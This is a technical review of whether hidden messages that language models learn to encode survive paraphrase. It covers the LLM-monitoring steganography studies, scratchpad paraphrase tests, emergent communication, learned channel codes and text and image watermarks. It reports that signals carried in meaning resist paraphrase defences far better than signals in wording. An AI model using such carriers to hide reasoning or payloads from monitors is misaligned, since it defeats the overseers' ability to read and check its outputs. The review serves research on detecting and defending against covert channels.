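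The calculation assumes that every bit flips independently with the same probability. For random payloads, this gives the minimum information that can survive at a given average error rate, because any pattern in the errors helps the reader recover the message. Suppose paraphrase completely scrambled 97.4% of the payloads and left the other 2.6% untouched. The average error rate would still be 48.7%, but about 44 bits would survive per 1,000 tokens instead of 0.9. Learned codes often make clustered errors in unaltered text, so the true figure could be well above the minimum. Counting the intact payloads after each prompt would help show how much information survives.

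The true figure could also be zero. If errors are independent, distinguishing a 48.7% error rate from guessing at three standard deviations takes about 100 texts with 128-bit payloads.

### Signals in wording and signals in meaning

A high error rate after paraphrase could mean that learned codes are fragile in general, or only that this model used a fragile carrier. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues compared carriers directly in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026). They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries of loan applications that revealed one hidden fact about each applicant. In a separate run, the same model read the summary and decided whether to accept the application.

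The hidden fact alone determined the correct decision, so the reader's accuracy is also the bit accuracy of a one-bit payload. A reader who used only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

Anwar and colleagues tested six signals, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. For each signal, they had the base version of the same model paraphrase 1,000 new summaries. They used a mild prompt, to keep every detail while standardizing the style, and an aggressive one, to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning. The table gives the reader's accuracy.

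| Carrier | Unedited | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Signals in meaning survived almost perfectly, even though the aggressive paraphraser replaced at least two-thirds of the word pairs in those summaries. Accuracy for one wording signal fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, apparently because the new wording pointed to the wrong value more often than not. A reader who knew this could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time, but would gain only 0.04 bits per summary.

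Aggressive paraphrase also damaged the summaries. A model compared 600 of them with their originals and judged that 16% had lost or changed important content, versus 3% after mild paraphrase. In one case, the paraphraser reported annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses. The paraphraser also tended to replace exact figures with vague descriptions, which made weak applications look better. With no hidden signal in the summaries, a reader's accuracy on applications that should be rejected fell from 67% to 59%.

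Lower accuracy after paraphrase can therefore mean that the signal is gone, that the summary is worse, or both. To separate these effects, Anwar and colleagues trained a second reader on ordinary summaries, without the code. They call the difference between the two readers' results the steganographic gap. For the two signals in meaning, aggressive paraphrase changed the gap from 48 to 42 percentage points and from 28 to 30. For the signals in wording, the gap disappeared and even became negative, meaning that the reader trained on the code did worse than the one that wasn't.

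These results are strong evidence that the carrier matters, but they do not show that a model can hide a long payload in meaning. One bit is easy to protect because the same signal can be repeated throughout a summary. Anwar and colleagues also chose the signals and taught them by example, and they caution that a code that emerged during ordinary training might be noisier and easier to remove. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found a similar pattern in reasoning text. Content-level signals survived ordinary paraphrase better than keywords did, but rewriting aimed at those signals weakened them greatly.

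### Does paraphrased reasoning lose its usefulness?

In the tests so far, researchers planted a known message and looked for it afterwards. With a model in ordinary use, nobody knows whether there is a message or how to read it. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tested indirectly for one kind of hidden information in the "scratchpad" where reasoning models write out their work before they answer. If a model also stored intermediate results in the scratchpad's wording or formatting, paraphrase should remove some of them and make the scratchpad less useful.

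Roger took 10,000 scratchpads with correct solutions to math problems, written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Other copies, which learned to answer with an empty scratchpad or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did poorly. The model therefore benefited from the reasoning in the scratchpads, apparently without needing its exact wording.

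Roger also deleted random words from the scratchpads before training a weaker base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the scratchpads were original or paraphrased, so the drop probably reflects how hard it is to learn from text with missing words. Random deletion is therefore a poor test for hidden information.

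Anthropic has repeated the paraphrase test on newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased scratchpads did not reduce that model's performance either. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports very similar performance with original and paraphrased scratchpads from 9,000 math transcripts. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model that had already completed most of its reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, lists no further repeat in its contents, but it ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

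A signal may have been hidden even if performance was similar, because it could have survived the paraphrase and both copies could have learned to use it. Roger acknowledges this possibility, so he had the paraphraser standardize the style and add random variation. Anwar and colleagues adapted their mild prompt from Roger's, and five of their six signals survived paraphrasing with it at 84% accuracy or better. A loss of performance would also have been ambiguous, because a paraphraser can remove useful reasoning or produce a style that is harder for the base model to learn.

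The test also cannot detect a payload unrelated to the task. If a math scratchpad carried a password in its wording, removing the password would not make the math worse. The repeated results are good evidence that these models did not depend heavily on fragile hidden signals to solve math problems, but they set no limit on how many bits such text could carry, so they cannot be converted into bits per 1,000 tokens.

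### Learned codes and watermarks on one measure

The table below converts the other measurements, using the capacity formula for flipped bits wherever a study gives bit accuracy. The rows for Anwar and colleagues assume that a summary takes 250 tokens. A dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a graph.

| System | Paraphraser | Bits per 1,000 tokens, unedited | Bits per 1,000 tokens, paraphrased |
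|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code, 128 bits (*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*) | Claude Haiku 4.5, highest error rate | at least 800 | 0.9 |
| Learned signals in wording (Anwar and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 0–1.5 |
| Learned signals in meaning (Anwar and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 2.9–4 |
| Best hand-built schemes (Roger and Greenblatt) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | about 12 |
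| Adapted watermarks (Roger and Greenblatt) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | – | under 5 |
| Low-distortion watermarks, 32 bits (Gloaguen and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | 10–22 | at most 0.03 |
| Watermarks of varying strength, 24 bits (*StealthInk*) | DIPPER and PEGASUS | 48–79 | 1.1–4.2 |

In unedited text, the 128-bit learned code carries at least 35 times as much information as the low-distortion watermarks. Under strong paraphrase, both keep about a thousandth of their information or less. The learned signals encoded in meaning carry far less to begin with but keep most of it. Learning the code does not seem to protect a message from paraphrase unless the message is encoded in meaning.

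After paraphrase, the learned code retains more information than the low-distortion watermarks, 0.9 bits compared with at most 0.03, mainly because it hides 17 times as many bits per token. It hides 1.8 bits per token, while the watermarks hide one bit in about nine tokens. Each of its bits also retains about twice as much information, but both error rates are so close to 50% that this difference may be due to chance.

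The systems also distort the text to different degrees. Gloaguen and colleagues chose settings that barely changed text quality. The ICML study measured how well a classifier could tell the model's texts from ordinary ones. Given a random pair with one text of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the signals carried by meaning changed the summaries much more. A reader who did not know the code made the right loan decision from these summaries 52% of the time, compared with 68% from ordinary ones. Some of this loss came from misleading content, which would be unacceptable in a watermark.

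A watermark's decoder relies on a secret key. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, the same trained model wrote and read the summaries, so its training took the place of a key. Neither method can recover words that the paraphraser has replaced.

The largest uncertainty is the effect of the paraphraser, because none of these studies tested a learned code and a watermark with the same one. The last two rows of the table suggest how much the choice can matter, although some of the marks in the *StealthInk* test were also much stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 might have left a different amount of the watermarks intact, and GPT-5-mini a different amount of the learned code.

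## Can training teach a model to add redundancy?

Training doesn't reward redundancy if every message arrives intact. So when paraphrasing breaks a learned code, the cause may be the training rather than a limit on what models can learn. Several experiments have trained networks while noise corrupted their messages, but most of these networks sent symbols, radio signals or images, and only a few wrote text.

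### Agents that learn with missing symbols

Researchers who study emergent communication give two networks a shared task and let them develop their own code. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, used the Lewis signaling game. A Speaker network receives a photograph and sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20 to a Listener network, which has to pick the photograph from a set of candidates. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the Listener chooses correctly and −1 otherwise.

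In the noisy version, the channel erases each symbol with a fixed probability, replacing it with an "unknown" mark. The Speaker is told only whether the Listener chose correctly, not which symbols were erased.

Ten symbols leave plenty of room for redundancy. Each can carry log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so a message can carry about 43 bits, and numbering 4,096 candidates needs only 12. The table compares agents trained without noise with agents trained with half the symbols masked. The last column is a benchmark calculated by assuming that every photograph has its own random ten-symbol codeword and that the Listener knows all the codewords.

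| Symbols masked in the test | Candidates | Trained without noise | Trained with 50% masked | Random codewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 1,024 | 11% | 82% | 95% |
| 50% | 4,096 | 6% | 68% | 92% |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy on a noisy channel without reducing it on a clean one. The agents also coped with noise levels they had not trained on. Whether they had trained with 25%, 50% or 75% of symbols masked, they lost almost no accuracy when tested with 25% masked, and their accuracy was about 80% with 50% masked and 30–40% with 75% masked. Much of the drop at 75% was unavoidable, since even random codewords would give only 56% accuracy with 1,024 candidates.

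Vital and colleagues measured redundancy more directly by masking between zero and five of the ten symbols, using ten different combinations for each number of masked symbols. With five symbols masked and 4,096 candidates, agents trained at the 50% noise level chose correctly about 75% of the time. Agents trained without noise fell to about the same accuracy with only one symbol masked. For these agents, the first symbol mattered most, and masking it could lower accuracy by around ten percentage points more than masking another.

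However, this test measures the Speaker and the Listener together. A Listener trained without noise had never encountered the "unknown" mark, so it may have failed on messages that still contained enough information. Training a new Listener on masked messages from the old Speaker would show how much of the improvement came from redundancy in the messages and how much from a better Listener.

The learned code also performs much worse than the random codewords. With random codewords, five surviving symbols are nearly always enough to identify one photograph in 4,096, because they can take 3.2 million different values. The agents probably did worse because their symbols describe what a photograph shows, so similar photographs get similar messages. Describing the content also lets the agents handle photographs they have never seen, which a list of random codewords would not allow.

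The benefit did not extend to other kinds of noise. When the researchers added random noise to the photographs and left the symbols intact, agents trained with masked symbols did no better than the others.

### Did discrete symbols prevent redundancy?

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues, 2021) reported that agents communicating by sound learned redundancy, while agents using discrete symbols did not.

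Their Speaker used a string of vowels, drawn from a set of five, to describe an object with four attributes, such as color and shape, each with five possible values. A speech synthesizer turned the vowels into sound, and the channel added background noise and room echo. In the version closest to the discrete one, a fixed speech recognizer then turned the sound back into vowels for the Listener.

Four vowels are exactly enough to name all 625 combinations of attributes, so a limit of eight leaves room to send everything twice. The table gives the share of attributes that the Listener identified correctly. Guessing would give 20%.

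| Channel during training | Maximum vowels | No noise or echo | Noisy meeting room | Noisy stairway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("discrete" agents) | 5 | 99% | 70% | 60% |
| Clean ("discrete" agents) | 8 | 100% | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy ("acoustic" agents) | 5 | 95% | 75% | 66% |
| Noisy ("acoustic" agents) | 8 | 95% | 73% | 64% |

The most important difference between the "discrete" and "acoustic" agents is that the discrete agents trained on a clean channel and encountered noise only in the test, while the acoustic agents trained with noise. The labels obscure this difference. The acoustic Speaker chose from the same five vowels, so its messages were just as discrete. Discreteness cannot be the obstacle in any case, because the agents of Vital and colleagues learned to cope with missing symbols while using a discrete vocabulary.

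The learning algorithm does not explain the conflict either. Eloff and colleagues used the same algorithm, a deep Q-network, for both groups in the table. Vital and colleagues succeeded with REINFORCE, an older method that had worked less well for Eloff and colleagues. Noise during training is the explanation that fits both studies.

The messages themselves suggest that the Speaker learned to add redundancy. When messages could have up to eight vowels, the acoustic Speaker repeated 2.7 pairs of neighboring vowels per message, compared with 1.6 for the discrete Speaker, and 0.9 triples, compared with 0.3. The acoustic agents had started as copies of the discrete ones, so an existing code became more repetitive after further training with noise. This is better evidence of a change in the Speaker than the masking test, because it is based on what the Speaker sent rather than what the Listener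 understood.

The longer messages contained more repetition but were not more reliable. Accuracy in noise was slightly lower with eight vowels than with five, even for agents that had trained with noise. Each extra vowel is another chance for an error, and a lost vowel may shift the ones after it. The repetition seems to have offset most of this damage. Some of it may not have been useful, because counting repeated pairs does not establish whether they carried information about the object.

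### How close do trained networks come to classical codes?

Engineers have trained networks on a much simpler version of the problem, sending random bits through a noisy channel. Jiang, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *Turbo Autoencoder*, trained one network to turn 100 bits into 300 numbers and another to recover the bits after the channel had added random noise to every number. The amount of redundancy is the same as in sending each bit three times, but training determines how the network uses it.

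Ordinary networks did poorly. A fully connected network, in which every input can affect every output, did worse than plain repetition. A convolutional network, which looks at a few neighboring bits at a time, did better but was still far worse than modern codes. To protect a bit well, a network must spread the bit's influence across the whole block, and the convolutional network could spread it only to nearby positions.

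The researchers solved this by building in the structure of turbo codes, a classical family of codes used in mobile networks. The encoder produces two streams of 100 numbers from the bits in their original order and a third from the same bits in a shuffled order. The decoder alternates between the two orders six times, starting each new pass from its latest estimates. Training determined everything else. Without the shuffle, performance was much worse.

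With it, the trained code matched or beat the best classical codes in heavy noise at a length of 100 bits. In lighter noise, it was worse than two of the classical families, partly because errors became so rare that the networks had few to learn from. It was also worse than ordinary turbo codes in long blocks. Under less standard noise, such as occasional large disturbances, it beat a turbo code, even one decoded by a trained network.

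Later work still relies on classical structure. *Serial vs. Parallel Turbo-Autoencoders and Accelerated Training for Learned Channel Codes* (2021) rearranged the parts of the turbo design to try to reach practical block lengths, and *DeepPolar* (2024) used deep learning to develop new variants of polar codes, another classical family. According to a March review, *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), the Turbo Autoencoder's advantage over conventional turbo codes is still in heavy noise of nonstandard kinds. Little is known about what such networks have learned, and *Towards Self-Organizing Channel Coding in 6G-Enabled IoT Networks* (2026), a November review, lists this as an open challenge.

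Training can therefore produce very good redundancy, not only simple repetition. For tiny messages, the network does not need to be given a structure. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network learned to encode four bits as seven values and matched the Hamming code, a classical code that corrects one flipped bit in seven.

Conditions in these experiments were much easier than in text. The noise never changed a number's position, and the researchers could generate unlimited examples. The training recipe for the Turbo Autoencoder had 480,000 updates, each on at least 500 random blocks, for a total of at least 240 million blocks. The numbers could also vary continuously, so a slightly better code gave a slightly lower error rate, and training could improve the code in small steps.

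Words cannot be changed gradually like this. The researchers ran into a mild form of this problem when they restricted the transmitted numbers to two values, +1 and −1. Training under this restriction from the start did not produce a good encoder, so they had to train it with continuous values first and then impose the restriction.

The researchers also trained the Turbo Autoencoder only to reduce the bit error rate, and they had no stable way to train it to recover every bit of a message correctly.

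### Hidden signals in images

Images are a closer comparison to hidden messages in text, because the network has to hide its bits in something that looks ordinary. One network did this without any researcher intending it. CycleGAN is a system that learns to convert images from one type to another and back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. The restored photographs contained details that were invisible in the maps, such as black dots on a white roof. The network had hidden these details in the maps as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

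CycleGAN was trained without noise, and the pattern it hid in the map was extremely fragile. Random noise of about 1% of the brightness range changed the restored photograph almost as much as any larger amount could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which compresses the image, also destroyed the reconstruction.

In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to hide 30 random bits in a small color image and a decoder to read them, with and without simulated damage to the image before decoding. After JPEG compression, the networks trained without damage read only 50% of the bits correctly, while those trained with simulated JPEG compression read 85%.

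This improvement could have come from a stronger signal or a different carrier rather than from redundancy. The training did strengthen the signal, making the average squared change to the image's brightness about 28 times as large. It also changed the carrier. JPEG mainly discards fine detail, and one of the simulations deleted most of it. Nothing hidden in the deleted detail could reach the decoder, however often the encoder repeated it, so the networks had to move the message to coarser features of the image.

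Cropping provides better evidence of redundancy, because it removes whole parts of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. Networks trained with cropping recovered at least 95% of the message's bits from a tenth of the image, so the message must have been present throughout. The design made this easy by giving the encoder a copy of the message at every pixel. But networks with the same design that trained without damage did no better than guessing after cropping, so the redundancy also depended on training that rewarded repeating the message.

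Even trained networks could benefit from a separate error-correcting code. At 85% bit accuracy with independent errors, all 30 bits would arrive intact less than 1% of the time, although by the capacity formula they could still carry about 12 bits of information. Zhu and colleagues found that a standard code could recover the whole message when at most 5% of the bits were wrong but usually failed at 10%. A later system, described in the survey *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021), applied such a code before the message entered the networks and decoded it after they returned their output. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) treats the trained networks as a noisy channel and calculates how much payload each transmitted bit can deliver.

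Robustness in images also tends to be limited to the kinds of damage used in training. *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (2025) reports that networks trained with simulated distortions often fail on distortions absent from their training. The agents in the Lewis game had the same weakness when noise was applied to the photographs instead of the symbols. A text model trained against one paraphraser might likewise fail against another.

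### Learning a watermark from examples

A text model can also learn to add redundancy by imitating a scheme that already includes it. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a program to add zero-bit watermarks to 640,000 text samples from Llama 2 7B. They then trained a copy of the model on the samples without giving it the key. This copy produced watermarked text using ordinary sampling.

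The table shows results for the green-list watermark in texts of 200 tokens. Each value is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the median marked text, so smaller values mean a stronger watermark.

| What determines the green list | Program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same list everywhere) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The previous token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
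| The two previous tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

The model learned a fixed list almost perfectly but barely learned a list that depended on two tokens. More training helped in a variant where the model learned from the program's token probabilities instead of samples. Training five times as long lowered the last value from 0.1 to 0.012. As with parity-based codes, rules that combine more inputs seem harder to learn from examples.

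The stronger learned marks remained detectable after random edits to roughly 20–30% of tokens, even though the training texts were undamaged. The original marks were redundant by design, so the model only had to imitate them. This didn't require noise during training, nor did it require the model to discover that redundancy helps. The learned mark was also easy to remove by further training on ordinary text.

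### A text watermark trained for its reader

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, use training to develop the signal. Their encoder consists of two small language models that rewrite an existing text, one producing the sentences that should carry a 0 and the other those that should carry a 1. A third model, the decoder, learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The encoder gets a reward when the decoder reads a bit correctly and when the new text stays close to the original in meaning.

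A 128-token text carried 5.6 bits on average, or about one bit per 23 tokens. In one version, the decoder also trained on damaged text. The table compares both versions with a multi-bit green-list watermark that the researchers adapted to the same task.

| Change to the text | Bit accuracy, undamaged training | Bit accuracy, decoder trained on damage | Bit accuracy, adapted green list |
|---|---|---|---|
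| None | 95.6% | – | 63.8% |
| Translation to Spanish and back | 82.1% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 2 7B | 71.4% | 84.9% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrase by PEGASUS | 73.9% | 86.5% | 48.2% |

This is a rare comparison of a learned code and a designed watermark under the same paraphrasers, and the learned code did much better. However, the green-list version was already weak in unedited text. The paraphrasers were also mild by current standards, and the encoder had first learned to paraphrase from examples generated by PEGASUS. Paraphrasing with GPT-5-mini might leave much less of the signal.

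According to the capacity formula for flipped bits, the learned watermark carries about 32 bits per 1,000 tokens in unedited text. After the three kinds of rewriting, 6 to 14 bits remain with the original decoder and 17 to 23 with the decoder trained on damaged text. The second range is higher than the roughly 12 bits that Roger and Greenblatt's best hand-built schemes retained in 2023, although their paraphraser was different.

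Training on damaged text roughly doubled or tripled the information that survived in the two paraphrase tests, but this does not show that the encoder learned to add redundancy. Only the decoder saw the damage. The encoder could adapt indirectly, because once the decoder learned to ignore fragile cues, the encoder was no longer rewarded for producing them. But the system assigns each bit to one sentence, so the encoder could not repeat a bit elsewhere and could at most put several cues for it in that sentence.

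Image researchers have separated these steps. *SepMark* (2023) describes a watermark whose encoder and decoder first train together on images without noise. The encoder is then fixed, and only the decoder trains on damaged images, so any gain in the second stage comes from better decoding.

Higher bit accuracy did not always make the text watermark easier to detect. After Llama 2 7B paraphrased the marked texts, the decoder trained on damaged text read more bits correctly than the original decoder but detected fewer of the texts (37% versus 44%, at a 1% false-positive rate). An unmarked text would match a given five-bit payload about 3% of the time, which is too often for a 1% false-positive rate, so the detector has to rely on the decoder's confidence in each bit.

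The writer can improve accuracy without adding redundancy to the text. When Xu and colleagues ran the encoder five times and kept the version the decoder read most accurately, bit accuracy in unedited text rose above 99%. As in Zamir's scheme, the writer checks its own output with the decoder. Loosening the requirement to preserve meaning also raised accuracy, to 97%, while a much stricter requirement lowered it to 76%. A stronger signal and more attempts can therefore improve the final score in ways that could be mistaken for error correction.

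### Redundancy or a different carrier?

The same ambiguity affects codes that language models work out through interaction. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reported that paraphrasing disrupted a code agents had already established, but that new, less accurate codes still formed when messages were constantly paraphrased. The agents may have learned to repeat a signal so that some of it got through, or they may have switched to features that the paraphraser kept. The receiving agent may also have learned to recognize the paraphrased signal.

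Accuracy after paraphrase cannot show whether a model has learned redundancy or only a sturdier carrier, but removing parts of the text could help. A redundant payload should survive the loss of any one sentence, while a payload with only a sturdier carrier should survive rewording but lose the bits in the missing sentence. By this standard, the evidence for learned redundancy is strongest in the Lewis game, where messages could survive the loss of half their symbols, and in the cropped images. The watermark by Xu and colleagues would lose a bit with every deleted sentence, and later bits could shift out of place.

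Even this test has limits for payloads of one or two bits, because a writer can signal them throughout a text without an error-correcting rule. Longer payloads are more informative because the writer can't repeat every bit everywhere and has to divide the available choices among the bits. A fair experiment would train two writer-reader pairs on random payloads of, say, 32 bits, one with a paraphraser between writer and reader and one without. It would then freeze both writers and train a new reader for each on paraphrased text. If the writer trained with the paraphraser still did better, the difference would have to be in its messages. Deleting sentences from those messages would show whether the writer had spread each bit across the text.
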